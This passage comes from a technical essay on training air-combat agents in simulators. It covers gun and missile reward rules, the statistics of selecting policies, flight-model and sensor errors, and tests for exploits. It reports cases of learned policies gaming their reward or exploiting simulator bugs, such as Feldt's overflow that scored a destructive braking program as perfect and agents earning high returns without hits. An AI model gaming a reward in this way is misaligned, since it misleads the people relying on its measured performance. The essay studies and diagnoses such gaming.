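Pope and colleagues drew the opposite lesson, suggesting that their agent could be a trustworthy wingman when survival comes first and aggressive nose-to-nose attacks are not feasible. Their agent had just lost to such attacks, which gave them an interest in arguing this, but the argument follows directly from a higher value for L.

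On the available evidence, Heron's attack was a sound tactic for the AlphaDogfight game, and its accurate aim was a real skill. The attack isn't clearly an exploit, because the designers wanted agents that could win gun fights and Heron's agent did so by aiming better. But much of the attack's value came from a gun that didn't require aiming ahead of the target, exact knowledge of the target's position, and the lack of a penalty for near collisions. Rerunning the final with simulated bullets, noisy positions and a penalty for close passes would show how much of the advantage remains, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

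Even a small change to the rule could matter. If the gun's minimum range were 1,000 ft instead of 500 ft, a perfect pass at 1,250 ft/s would do 0.64 damage instead of 1.00. Both aircraft would usually survive the first merge and have to turn for another attack, a phase in which Lockheed Martin's agent did better.

### Lucky hits and unlucky misses

The AlphaDogfight gun always does the same damage for the same aim and range, but missile simulations usually give each shot a *probability of kill*, the chance that it destroys its target. If the reward depends only on the result, training discourages firing from a good position after an unlucky miss and encourages poor shots after a lucky hit.

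Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues (2015), in *Rewarding Air Combat Behavior in Training Simulations*, proposed rewarding the quality of the shot instead of its result. When a missile reaches its target, the simulator calculates its probability of kill but leaves the target unharmed, and the fight continues. The first missile earns its probability of kill as a reward. Each later missile earns the same share of whatever remains from an initial total of 1. If $P_n$ is the probability of kill of the nth missile to reach a target, its reward is

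$$r_n = P_n\,(1-P_1)(1-P_2)\cdots(1-P_{n-1})$$

*Calculated Moves* (Toubman, 2020), a doctoral thesis, develops the idea of rewarding each missile by its chance of making the first kill. For example, if the first missile has a 10% chance of a kill, it earns 0.1. If the second has an 80% chance, it earns 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, the probability that the first fails and the second succeeds. This leaves 0.18 for any later missiles. A team's total reward is therefore its chance of having made the first kill, given the shots that both sides fired. The formula still rewards winning, but uses the average result instead of a single lucky or unlucky one.

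The 2015 experiment put two learning aircraft against one scripted opponent. The learners used *dynamic scripting*, a method that assembles a list of if-then rules for each fight and gives more weight to rules that did well. A missile's probability of kill fell in a straight line from 100% at launch to zero after 80 km, so it was 50% after 40 km. Toubman and colleagues compared the corrected reward with a binary reward, which gave 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and a hand-made reward, which assigned three-quarters of its value to winning and an eighth each to good use of time and missiles.

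Training ran for 150 rounds for each combination of reward and opponent tactic. Once learning had levelled off, the corrected reward did 10.9% to 15.0% better than the win/loss reward and 10.0% to 19.4% better than the hand-made one. The opponent that dodged missiles took the longest to beat, but the learners' win rate against it rose from about 30% to over 70% with the corrected reward.

The thesis repeats the comparison with a more forgiving missile, which always kills within 50 km and becomes less reliable beyond that, until it runs out of fuel at 80 km. The comparison used 75,000 simulated fights for each reward.

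| Final win rate | Win/loss reward | Hand-made reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic opponent | 71.5% | 72.8% | 79.2% |
| Close-range opponent | 64.5% | 61.0% | 72.3% |
| Evasive opponent | 57.1% | 57.4% | 68.3% |
| Mixed tactics | 60.9% | 58.6% | 66.0% |
| Average | 63.5% | 62.5% | 71.5% |

The average improvement over the win/loss reward is 8 percentage points, or 12.6% in relative terms. The corrected reward didn't make the agents learn significantly faster, and its advantage appeared only after the first 40 to 80 fights.

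Removing luck may not account for the whole improvement. Missiles did no harm under the corrected reward, so fights continued after the first hit and gave the agents more shots to learn from. The corrected reward also penalized mediocre scripts more, because of how the rules' weights were updated. In the thesis, a win added 50 to a rule's weight and a loss subtracted 25, a limit that Toubman set so that one bad result would not eliminate a good rule. A script that wins 40% of its fights therefore gains 5 per fight on average under the win/loss reward. Under the corrected reward, it receives about 0.4 per fight, which the update formula turns into a loss of 10.

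The same limit may explain why the hand-made reward did no better than counting wins. The reward could be as high as 0.25 for a loss in which the agents survived a long time and fired many missiles. But the update formula subtracts 25 for any reward of 0.25 or less, so a narrow loss had the same effect on the rules as a complete failure. Toubman blames the added terms for time and missiles, which could still have hurt by making some wins count for less than others.

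### A gun that kills in a hundredth of a second

The 2025 simulator by Selmonaj and colleagues also decides kills by chance, but the chance is 80% in each 0.01-second step, so the result of an attack is almost certain. A kill takes 1.25 steps on average, or 0.0125 seconds.

The rule for a kill changes the value of a brief pass. Suppose an attacker's nose swings past an opponent at 15° per second. The AlphaDogfight cone is 2° wide, so the opponent spends 0.13 seconds in it and loses at most 13% of its health. The newer gun zone is 8° wide, so the opponent spends about half a second in it, or 53 steps, and has practically no chance of surviving if the attacker keeps firing. At its far end, 3.5 km away, the zone is about 490 m across, nearly fifty times an F-16's wingspan.

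The AlphaDogfight rule rewards an agent for holding its aim, because each further step adds damage. Under the 80% rule, the first step provides 80% of the value of an attack and the first three provide over 99%, so an agent gains a great deal from pointing its nose at the opponent first and almost nothing from holding its aim.

The effect is largest when two aircraft meet head-on. The table covers the case where both fire at every step once they are on target and the simulator resolves their shots simultaneously. The last column uses the attack policy's rewards (1 point for a head-on kill and −5 for losing the aircraft) but leaves out the small penalty for each shot.

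| Agent's head start | Chance of killing the opponent | Chance of losing its own aircraft | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 83% | −3.3 |
| 0.01 s | 97% | 17% | +0.1 |
| 0.02 s | 99% | 3% | +0.8 |

If neither agent has a head start, both aircraft are destroyed in two-thirds of the exchanges. A lead of a hundredth of a second is enough to make the attack roughly break even. No pilot could react to such a small difference, and a slight delay in a real sensor or control system would erase it.

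The gun is just as deadly from the front as from behind, but the reward partly compensates for this. A kill from directly behind earns 10 points and carries little risk, so training strongly favors an attack policy that avoids head-on meetings. The penalty of 0.1 points per shot does less to offset the gun's power, because a kill takes 1.25 shots on average and so loses only about 0.13 points. The penalty mainly discourages firing at nothing, which would lose 10 points per second.

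These are calculations from the published rules. Selmonaj and colleagues do not report the angles from which their agents made kills, so the effect on tactics remains an inference. When their trained F-16 attack policy fought an earlier version of itself, it won 64% of the fights, lost 15% and drew 21%. The draws occurred despite the deadly gun, perhaps because each agent had learned to stay out of the other's gun zone.

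The effect of the 80% rule also depends on the length of a step, whereas AlphaDogfight sets its damage per second. If the newer simulator ran at 50 steps per second instead of 100, the chance per step would have to rise to 96% to keep the gun equally deadly. At 100 steps per second, the chance would have to fall from 80% to 1% for a kill to take one second on average, which is about how long the AlphaDogfight gun takes at its closest range.

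## Errors in the simulated aircraft, sensors and weapons

The AlphaDogfight gun cone is a deliberate, published simplification. Simulators also contain unintended errors, such as a table of lift values that stops too early or a missile that flies slower than the real one. These errors matter more than they would if policies encountered them at random, because training favours whatever scores well in the simulator, whether the score comes from good flying or from exploiting an error.

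### Why picking the best policy also picks errors

For any policy π, the gap between simulation and reality can be written as an error term:

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) = J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - \varepsilon(\pi)$$

Here J is a measure of performance, such as a win rate, and ε is positive when the simulator flatters the policy.

Suppose a team trains 1,000 policies that would each win half of their real fights. Simulator errors shift each policy's simulated win rate by an independent, normally distributed amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The team then picks the policy with the highest simulated win rate. The largest of 1,000 such errors is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen policy wins about 66% of its simulated fights but would still win only 50% of real ones.

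| Policies compared | Inflation if all are equally good | Inflation if true quality varies as much as the error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 standard deviations | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.4 |

The last column is closer to practice, because some policies really are better than others. If errors have standard deviation σ, true quality has standard deviation τ, and m is the figure in the middle column, the winner's expected error is

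$$\frac{m\,\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}$$

When σ, the standard deviation of simulator error across policies, equals τ, the standard deviation of their true skill, error accounts for half of the winner's apparent lead over the average policy. That share falls to a tenth when σ is a third of τ. In both cases, searching harder improves the winner but also increases the part of its score that will not carry over outside the simulator.

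Real policies are not independent. An error that helps all of them equally inflates every score without changing which policy the team picks, so 1,000 similar policies behave like a smaller number of different ones. Real errors also aren't normally distributed, which makes the problem worse. If one policy in the thousand exploits a bug that raises its score by ten standard deviations, the team will pick it almost every time.

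Training can also lead a policy to simulator errors that no random policy would have hit, because each of its thousands of updates moves the policy slightly towards a higher simulated return. The Interconnects essay *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* calls this over-optimisation on odd features of a simulator. Its example is a simulated cheetah that developed a strange way of running after researchers had carefully tuned the learning algorithm. This fits the argument above, since a stronger optimiser searches more of the simulator.

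Luck in testing inflates a winner's score in the same way. Pope and colleagues entered version 9b of PHANG-MAN in the AlphaDogfight final because it had the best wins-minus-losses total. Among the seven versions with three low-level policies, 9b scored about 20 points above the average. With a standard error of 14 points per total, the best of seven equally good versions would typically score about 19 points above the average. Chance could therefore explain 9b's whole lead. The gap between 9b and version 10 also looks like weaker evidence of a real difference, because they were the best and worst of the seven.

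Running more test fights would show whether a result was due to luck, but it would not correct an error in the simulator's model. The policy in the first example would keep winning 66% of its fights in the same simulator however often the team tested it.

### An aircraft-stopping program that broke its simulator

The clearest aviation case comes from 1990s research on evolving programs, not from reinforcement learning. Robert Feldt, at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, used genetic programming to evolve programs that controlled the brakes of a system that stops a landing aircraft with a cable. In genetic programming, a computer generates many programs, keeps the ones that score best, and combines and mutates them to make the next generation. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures,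 describes what happened.

Evolution produced nearly perfect programs almost at once, even for heavy bombers, though Feldt had expected the problem to take many generations. After finding no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, Feldt suspected the physics simulator. The programs were creating a force too large for the computer to store, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. It then calculated no stress on the aircraft, hook, cable or pilot and gave a perfect score to a program that would have torn a real aircraft apart.

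The requirements in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) show why the overflow was so valuable. A program had to stop the aircraft within 335 m without subjecting the pilot to more than 2.8 g or exceeding limits on the cable and hook. Stopping from the top speed of 100 m/s in that distance takes an average of 1.5 g, which leaves limited room for error. The overflow removed this difficulty by recording a force of zero. In the published experiment, the best of 80 programs failed 392 of 10,000 tests.

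This is a true exploit, because the programs scored well through the error and someone identified the mechanism. Some details are uncertain. The anecdote places the system on an aircraft carrier, while Feldt's paper describes a runway. The anecdote also attributes the error to floating-point overflow, but standard floating-point numbers overflow to infinity rather than rolling over as fixed-size integers typically do, so part of the calculation may have used integers.

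Feldt warned that the environment that scored the programs had to be free of errors, and called it "a single point of failure". His simulator also left out the inertia of the hydraulics and the oscillation caused by stretch in the tape. Unlike the overflow, these omissions were deliberate and documented.

Other cases in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* involve the way simulators advance time. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures that swam by twitching small body parts very quickly. His simulator at first used Euler's method, which assumes that velocity and acceleration stay constant during each step. For a part that swings back and forth like a weight on a spring, this multiplies the energy at every step by

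$$1 + \omega^2\,\Delta t^2$$

where ω is the angular frequency and Δt is the length of the step. With steps of a fiftieth of a second, one swing per second roughly doubles the energy each second. At five swings per second, the energy grows by 40% in a single step. A search for speed therefore leads straight to fast twitching.

In a later project by Cheney and colleagues, the simulator took longer steps for creatures with fewer cells, to save computing time. Evolution produced creatures with very few cells, whose lower parts sank into the ground between steps. The simulator then pushed them out with enough force to propel them along. The creatures' design affected the accuracy of their own simulation, which is worth preventing in any simulator.

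Air combat simulators are less prone to these faults. Sun and Tan cap the flight model's time steps at 0.02 seconds in the faster version of their simulator, and compute missile paths with a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which is far more accurate than Euler's. Neither measure corrects errors in the simulated forces.

### Where a flight model is least reliable

A flight dynamics model usually looks up the aircraft's lift and drag in tables, based on its speed and *angle of attack*, the angle at which the air meets the wing. The tables are most reliable in ordinary flight. Near a stall, the airflow separates from the wing and the forces change abruptly. The forces can also depend on what the aircraft did a moment earlier, which a table indexed only by the present state can't represent.

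Aerodynamic tables also cover a limited range of angles of attack. If a table stops at 45°, simulators commonly use its last value for anything higher. An aircraft at 70° would then have the drag and control response of one at 45°. A policy might be able to use this error to stop abruptly, let an opponent fly past and recover in a way that no real aircraft could. This example is hypothetical, but training could favor such a maneuver because sudden changes of speed or direction help win dogfights.

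Smith, Dike and colleagues (2000), in *Classifier systems in combat*, used a genetic method to evolve rules for new fighter manoeuvres at high angles of attack in a digital simulation. They aimed to discover tactics, not to fly an aircraft automatically. Exploits are likely when a system searches for novelty at high angles of attack, where the model is weakest, but their account of novel manoeuvres is not evidence of one.

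Pope and colleagues call JSBSim, the flight model behind AlphaDogfight, very accurate by the standards of the field, but Sun and Tan list the limits of its aircraft models among the weaknesses of their own simulator. Neither group identifies a specific fault in the F-16 model that a policy has exploited.

Many studies use simpler flight models. A *point-mass model* treats the aircraft as a single moving point with a speed, a heading and a climb angle. It doesn't simulate the aircraft rolling or swinging its nose round, so the path bends as soon as the policy commands a turn. A real fighter first has to roll, which gives its opponent time to react. Of the 22 studies that Pierron and Lahire tabulate, eight use JSBSim and seven use a custom simulator, one of which is a flat grid with no altitude. Two more use B-ACE, an open simulator with a simplified link between altitude and speed. Trading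 height for speed is central to real air combat, so an error in that link could change which tactics work.

Another weak point of detailed flight models is the link between the policy's commands and the control surfaces. PHANG-MAN's policies could set new stick, rudder and throttle positions 50 times per second. If a real actuator moves a surface at 60° per second, the surface moves 1.2° in one step and takes about 33 steps to swing 40°. In a simulator without that limit, a policy could reverse its controls completely at every step and get a response each time, whereas with the limit the surface would barely move and the policy would gain little. Researchers therefore can't tell from the commands alone whether rapid switching is an exploit, because that depends on the actuator model.

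Limits on acceleration matter even more. In a level turn at speed V and load factor n (the number of g), the turn rate is

$$\omega = \frac{g\sqrt{n^2-1}}{V}$$

If a simulator allows 12 g in an airframe built for 9 g, the agent will learn to use the extra turn rate. At 450 knots, an aircraft turns at about 22° per second at 9 g and 29° per second at 12 g. The difference adds up to more than 70° over ten seconds, enough to decide most dogfights. Leaving out the pilot's own g limit is an error when simulating a crewed aircraft, but accurate for an unmanned one.

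Errors like these can be hard to detect from results. Pierron and Lahire note that many studies match identical aircraft against each other. If a simulator error lets both aircraft make the same impossible turn, each side still wins about half of its fights, so the win rate looks normal.

### The same policy in five aircraft

Sun and Tan provide the best measurement of how much a policy depends on its flight model. They trained a policy only on the F-16, with a conventional flight controller moving the control surfaces. They then tested it in five aircraft, for 960 fights each, against a fixed rule-based opponent. Half of the tests used a controller tuned for the aircraft being flown, and the other half used the F-16's settings.

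| Aircraft | Win rate with its own controller settings | Win rate with the F-16's settings |
|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 52.8% | 53.1% |
| F-15 | 47.4% | 24.9% |
| F-4N | 32.5% | 26.0% |
| F/A-18 | 22.0% | 1.9% |
| F-22 | 80.1% | 0.0% |

The difference was most striking in the F-22, where the policy never won with the F-16's settings but, with suitable settings, did better than in the aircraft it had trained on. A policy trained on all five aircraft still won only 0.3% of its F-22 fights without matched settings, compared with 77.1% with them.

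The table shows how much an error in the controller beneath the policy can affect performance. A team with the wrong controller settings for an unfamiliar aircraft might see a policy fail completely and blame its tactics. The policy tested here did not gain from a modelling error, however, and nothing suggests that its success in the F-16 relied on one.

### Missiles from public data

A policy trained in a simulator learns to evade that simulator's model of a missile. *BVR Gym* (Scukins, Klein and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator from the Swedish aircraft maker Saab and the KTH Royal Institute of Technology. Because the performance of real missiles is secret, its missile model is based on public estimates, and the paper cites the Wikipedia article on the American AIM-120. After launch, the simulated missile accelerates, climbs into thinner air and then steers by *proportional navigation*,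 a standard rule that turns a missile in proportion to how fast its line of sight to the target rotates.

In one missile-evasion task, the agent receives no reward until the missile hits or runs out of energy. It is then rewarded according to the *miss distance*, the closest the missile came to the aircraft. This is a sensible measure of evasion, but it also rewards the agent for exploiting any weakness in the missile's guidance rule. If a particular turn always defeats proportional navigation, the agent will learn that turn, which may not work against a missile with better guidance.

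Sun and Tan show how much the guidance rule can matter by changing only that rule in simulated launches of an AIM-120C5 missile at an F-16 flying straight, 16.2 nautical miles away.

| Guidance | Time to hit | Speed at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional navigation | 36 s | Mach 1.35 |
| Several stages, including a climb | 28 s | Mach 1.71 |

An aircraft running away at 300 m/s covers 2.4 km in those eight seconds. The faster missile also arrives with about 60% more kinetic energy, so it can turn harder at the end. An escape that barely works against the first missile could easily fail against the second. Sun and Tan call the comparison a qualitative check because the original flight paths no longer exist. It is evidence that the missile model is sensitive, but it involved no learned policy, so it doesn't show whether any agent has exploited that sensitivity.

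Scukins and colleagues say of tactics in general that small changes in equipment can drastically change the outcome of a fight. A policy tuned closely to one missile may therefore be less useful than a cruder one that leaves a margin for error.

### Seeing everything

Most of the 22 studies in Pierron and Lahire's table say little about how an aircraft finds its opponent.

| Radar in the simulation | Studies |
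|---|---|
| None | 11 |
| Lock-on, missile guidance and warnings only, with the opponent always visible | 3 |
| Simplified limits on what the policy observes | 3 |
| Detection as well as lock-on and missile guidance | 4 |
| Radar use for the target aircraft | 1 |

Radar therefore affects the policy's observations in at most eight of the 22. One of the eleven without radar is a navigation task with no opponent, so leaving radar out does no harm there.

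PHANG-MAN's environment gave its agent relatively generous data, which was free of noise and included the opponent's rates of rotation. These rates are especially useful because an aircraft usually rolls before it turns. An agent that reads the opponent's roll rate 50 times a second can begin to respond before the opponent's path bends. A pilot can also see a roll, but later and much less precisely. Even a delay of a tenth of a second matters, because an opponent crossing at 700 ft per second moves 70 ft in that time, which is more than the radius of the AlphaDogfight gun cone at any range.

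*The Future of Air Warfare*, by the Washington defence think tank CSBA, similarly argues that the contest as a whole gave the AI a large built-in advantage because reaction time at close quarters decided kills.

If a tactic works only with perfect information, it scores because the simulator omits the limits of real sensors, even though the organisers openly chose to omit them.

Several groups have made the simulated sensing more realistic. Bae and colleagues gave their agent a forward-facing radar whose errors grow with distance. The agent could see an opponent outside the radar's view only under simplified rules for eyesight. They used a neural network with memory so that the policy could combine several poor measurements into a better estimate. Kong and colleagues limited radar to a restricted cone and a range of 20 nautical miles, and let teammates communicate only within 6,000 ft of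 each other. B-ACE reveals the enemy only inside a radar cone and doesn't let teammates share what they see. BVR Gym always gives the agent the positions of aircraft but hides missiles after launch, so the agent has to work out the danger from where and when the missile was fired.

Researchers avoid partial observation partly because it makes training harder and partly because of secrecy. Pierron and Lahire point out that the performance of military radars is usually classified, so open research can't fully reproduce it. Without the real figures, a researcher doesn't know how much the simulated radar differs from a real one, or whether the difference helps the agent. Varying the radar's properties during training can make a policy less dependent on one guess, but the researcher still has to guess what range of values to use.

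Private simulators may contain better data, but outsiders can't check. Four of the 22 studies use WUKONG, a closed Chinese simulator, including the three in which the opponent is always visible. Using a more detailed simulator evidently doesn't guarantee realistic sensing.

The US Air Force tests learned policies on VISTA, a modified F-16. According to *Training Environment for High Performance* (2025), VISTA does not integrate real-world sensors or uncooperative adversaries. A policy could therefore fly well on it and still depend on information that a combat aircraft would lack.

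### One part in a million

Pope and colleagues at Lockheed Martin found that identical starting positions sometimes led to different results when they moved their agent to a graphics processor of a different design from the one used in training. Some fights that the agent would have won became losses, and some losses became wins. They traced the difference to the neural networks, whose outputs on the two processors differed by about one part in a million, even with the same inputs and software.

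They suspected that the processors rounded numbers differently, but did not confirm it. Small differences can grow during a fight because each aircraft reacts to the other, so a change in one side's moves changes the other's. A difference that doubles every second grows about a millionfold in 20 seconds. By comparison, differences of a millionth that simply added up over 15,000 steps would total 0.015, which is unlikely to have much effect on the fight. The selector could speed up the growth, because a tiny change can make it switch policies when two low-level policies score almost equally.

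As a remedy, the team trained every policy on truncated numbers, with six decimal places for the state and two for the actions. Two outputs that differ by a millionth then usually become the same action. The actions differ only when the outputs fall on opposite sides of a cut-off, which happens about once in 10,000 numbers if the values are spread evenly. With four controls and 50 steps per second, this would happen about every 50 seconds. The two actions would then differ by 0.01, far more than the outputs did before truncation. Truncation should therefore keep many short fights identical, but it can't guarantee this for long ones.

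Truncation did no visible harm to performance. Version 7, which had no truncation, scored 111 in the team's tests. Version 8, which truncated only the selector's numbers, scored 98, and version 9a, which truncated everything, scored 116. Differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

The best-documented numerical fault in air combat learning is sensitivity to the type of processor. Changing the processor turned wins into losses and losses into wins, but Pope and colleagues report no consistent advantage from either type. An exploit would have produced a gain that depended on one processor. The sensitivity still matters when comparing agents, because the result of a single replayed fight may depend more on the hardware than on the policy. Sun and Tan warn that the two versions of their simulator may also produce different flight paths.

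### Suspicions without a mechanism

Programme manager Dan Javorsek suspected that a "weird digital artifact" was behind the AlphaDogfight result, but he never named it. He told reporters that modelling and simulation is "doomed to succeed", a remark that The Next Web linked to the perfect information in a simulation. Feldt was also suspicious of results that looked too good, and then found the faulty calculation. Nobody appears to have published a similar finding for AlphaDogfight.

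Work in AFSIM, the US Defense Department's standard combat simulation tool, hasn't produced a clear case of an agent exploiting a model error either. In the RAND report *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained agents in AFSIM to plan highly simplified missions against air defences. They warn that reward functions can change an agent's behaviour drastically and unexpectedly, but that is a fault in the reward, not in AFSIM. They also recommend balancing a simulator's speed against how well its results carry over to the real world. Pope and colleagues recount that an earlier agent based on fuzzy logic beat a graduate of the Air Force's weapons school in AFSIM, but the win doesn't show whether a model error contributed.

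It is unclear why so few cases have been confirmed. Flight models may be good enough that exploits are rare, especially when a conventional controller sits between the policy and the aircraft. Researchers may also have missed some exploits, which are harder to spot in a fighter that turns 10% too tightly than in a simulated creature that swims by twitching, because the fighter just appears to be flown well.

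## Testing for exploits and repairing them

A policy's average return rises both when it finds an exploit and when it learns to fight better. Researchers need other evidence to tell the two apart, and each of the usual tests can miss an exploit.

| Test | Input | Output | How it can miss an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging each reward term | The value of every term at every step | The term behind a rise in return | The exploit pays through a term that ought to rise, such as hits |
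| Scoring by results | Frozen agents, fixed opponents and starts | Wins, draws and losses | The rules are at fault, so the exploit counts as a win |
| Counting endings | The reason each fight ended | Shares for gunfire, crashes, time limits and exits | One label covers two causes, such as shooting and ramming |
| Pilot review | Playbacks | A judgement of the tactics | The pilot sees too few fights, or the exploit looks like good flying |

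### High returns without hits

Sun and Tan's simulator has the first two tests built in, because it records the result of each fight and the breakdown of the reward. If the survival term rises while the missile-outcome term stays flat, for example, the agent may have learned to keep its distance.

Total return alone can be badly misleading. Li, Zuo and colleagues tested agents with one missile each against an aircraft flying in circles. The table shows six of their eight results, in order of return. SAC and DSAC-v2 are standard reinforcement-learning algorithms.

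| Agent | Fights won by missile | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based script | 100% | −931 |
| Learning plus imitation, adaptive weighting | 96.5% | −1,187 |
| DSAC-v2 | 0% | −1,198 |
| Learning plus imitation, fixed schedule | 96.0% | −1,313 |
| SAC | 76.0% | −2,030 |
| Imitation only | 65.0% | −3,055 |

The DSAC-v2 agent never hit its target but earned a higher return than an agent that won three-quarters of its fights, so choosing by return would favor it. Li, Zuo and colleagues explain that it still followed the opponent closely, which kept its penalties for distance and poor aim small. Over a fight of up to 1,900 steps, small reductions in penalty at each step can add up to more than the 800 points for a hit.

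A logged return can also differ from the return the agent is trained to maximise, because logs often leave out discounting. In one task in Greco's thesis, an F-16 earns up to 3 points per step for being near a target point, level with it and heading towards it, and 1,000 points for arriving, which ends the episode. An aircraft that circles just outside the target earns about 2 points per step, so its logged return after 800 steps is about 1,600, more than a quick arrival would earn. With the thesis's discount factor of 0.99, however, circling forever has a discounted return of only about 200, so the training objective still favours arriving.

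Greco also tallied how these episodes ended. Early in training, crashes fell almost to zero while time-outs rose sharply, because the agent had learned to keep the aircraft under control but not to reach the target. From the crash count alone, the task would have looked nearly solved.

### What pilots can see in a playback

Pope and colleagues report that the experts who reviewed Lockheed Martin's low-level policies watched "a few playbacks". A single training run had tens of thousands of fights. If an exploit appears in 5% of fights, five randomly chosen playbacks have only a 23% chance of including it, and reviewers would need 59 for a 95% chance. They can find exploits with far fewer playbacks by picking fights with unusual endings or an unusually large contribution from one reward term.

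Good displays also help reviewers find exploits. DeMay and colleagues describe a viewer, modelled on the debriefing tools at two US air bases, that showed each agent's control commands and the flight control system's response next to the flight paths. A reviewer could therefore notice a policy that switched its controls back and forth at every step, even if the flight path looked smooth.

Aurora Flight Sciences, the Boeing subsidiary that came third in the AlphaDogfight Trials, used visualisation tools to help its experts find faults, and checked its agents in virtual reality. Hussain, Gaudio and colleagues (2021) list these methods in a workshop presentation, *The intersection between Machine Learning & Guidance, Navigation, and Controls (GNC)*. They recommend relying on experts where trust matters, but warn that performance and trust are hard to balance. A pilot may object to a tactic only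 because it is unfamiliar, as Heron's head-on attacks were.

### Opponents and starting positions

An agent can also overfit to its opponents, winning with a tactic that works only against them. Lockheed Martin's team began training against easy scripted opponents. Once the agent was winning more than it lost, the team added earlier versions of the agent, its separate low-level policies, and imitations of competitors' agents, for a pool of up to thirty opponents.

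Once the agent had fought each of the thirty opponents 100 times, the software set each opponent's share of future fights from the latest 100 results against it, giving harder opponents more fights. Each share had to stay between 0.2% and 11.7%, compared with 3.3% if all were equal. The lower limit kept the agent fighting opponents it had already beaten, which gave it some protection against forgetting how to win. The upper limit kept any one difficult opponent from dominating the training.

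APL's self-play system chose opponents by Elo rating, the measure of skill used in chess, and typically picked the stronger ones more often. This works well when agents can be ranked in a single order. But if agent A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, all three can end up with the same rating even though each usually loses to one of the others. An old agent with a low rating may also have one tactic that defeats the newest agent. Lockheed Martin's rule would schedule more fights against the old agent, while a rule based on overall skill would seldom pick it.

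Agents can also overfit to their starting positions. Lockheed Martin's team knew roughly which starts the competition would use and included them in a quarter of its training fights. From version 6 onwards, it added random noise to those starts to reduce this risk. Over 300 test fights, version 6 won 95 more than it lost, compared with 63 more for version 3, which used the same low-level policies. The noise may not have caused this difference, because version 3 also had an extra network for processing past observations and the gap is less than two standard errors. The test starts also resembled the competition's, so the comparison didn't test whether noise helped from unfamiliar positions.

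In those tests, the team did take the simple precaution of running each of 50 scenarios twice, with the agent flying each side once, so that a better starting position on one side would not inflate the agent's results.

### How self-play settles on narrow tactics

Self-play gives an agent opponents at its own level, but they share its habits. If every copy breaks left after a head-on pass, none learns to respond to an opponent that breaks right.

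*Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that agents in pure self-play can cycle, because each learns to beat only the current opponent, and that overfitting can make them exploitable. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that they forget how to beat older versions. It addresses this with *prioritised fictitious self-play*, which draws opponents from a pool of past policies and favours the harder ones, much as Lockheed Martin's team did.

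*Reinforcement Learning Based Self-play and State Stacking Techniques* tested four self-play air combat agents for 1,000 fights each against an agent trained without self-play. The three that had trained against relatively sophisticated opponents each won between 726 and 758 fights and lost about 100. The fourth, which had trained against the least sophisticated opponents, won 574 and lost 309. Self-play helped in every case, but how much it helped depended heavily on the training opponents. All four agents faced the same test opponent, so the results don't show how they would perform against one with a different style.

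A tougher test is to freeze the finished agent and train a new opponent solely to beat it. If that opponent soon wins most of its fights with one simple manoeuvre, the agent's tactics are too narrow, however well it does against its own past versions.

### Larger penalties and timid agents

If the fault is in the reward, the simplest repair is to increase the penalty for the unwanted behaviour. This can also discourage useful flying that resembles it. Suppose an attack succeeds half the time, earns 250 points when it does, and adds δ to the chance of crashing. With a crash penalty of P, attacking pays only if

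$$0.5 \times 250 > \delta P$$

With a crash penalty of 250, the attack is worthwhile up to an added crash risk of 50%. Raising the penalty to 5,000 lowers that limit to 2.5%. At the higher penalty, an agent early in training that crashes in one hard turn out of ten would learn to avoid hard turns, and may never get enough practice to make them safely.

Greco's dogfight agents look like an example, because some never landed a shot. The thesis compares a zero-sum reward with one that scores each aircraft separately, using self-play in which one agent trains while the other stays frozen.

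| What each agent observes | Reward | Training | Average shots landed by each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft | Zero-sum | Short | 0 and 0 |
| Both aircraft | Separate | Short | 6.7 and 2.5 |
| Both aircraft | Separate | Long | 15.0 and 1.7 |
| Its own aircraft and the geometry between them | Separate | Long | 8.3 and 1.3 |
| Its own aircraft only | Zero-sum | Short | 0 and 0 |
| Its own aircraft only | Separate | Short | 2.5 and 4.0 |

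Both rewards subtract 5,000 points for a crash, so the penalty alone can't explain why only the zero-sum agents failed to hit anything. Greco attributes the difference to the unstable learning signal from a purely competitive reward.

The published formulas suggest two other explanations. Under the zero-sum reward, an agent gains 5,000 points if its opponent crashes but less than 1 point per step for a better position, so it may gain more by waiting for a mistake than by attacking. The zero-sum reward also uses a gun zone of 900 m and 15°, while the separate reward uses 1,500 m and 30°, which encloses about 18 times the volume. If Greco counted shots with each reward's own zone, they were much easier to land under the separate reward. Greco used one random seed for all the runs and ten fights for each test, so luck in training may also have affected the results.

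Another weakness of the longer run is that one agent landed nearly nine times as many shots as the other. Greco concludes that self-play may have settled on a dominant agent and a weak one instead of a balanced pair. The stronger agent's score is therefore little evidence of how well it would do against a competent opponent.

Greco's agent did worse as the tasks became more realistic. Trained with PPO, a common learning algorithm, it reached a fixed target in a simple simulator in all ten tests. With randomly placed targets, it succeeded in eight of ten tests in that simulator but only 28 of 100 in JSBSim. Giving the agent a memory raised its JSBSim successes to 44 of 100. The rewards changed along with the flight dynamics, so realism may not account for the whole drop. Greco found that high-fidelity dogfights were more sensitive to reward details and starting conditions, so a reward tuned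 in a simple simulator needs testing again in a detailed one.

### Letting training set the penalty

A designer may know what crash rate is acceptable but not what penalty would achieve it. In a *constrained* Markov decision process, the designer keeps crashes out of the reward and gives them a separate cost with a limit. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes the usual way to solve the problem, which combines the two through a *Lagrange multiplier*, λ:

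$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big[J_C(\pi) - d\big]$$

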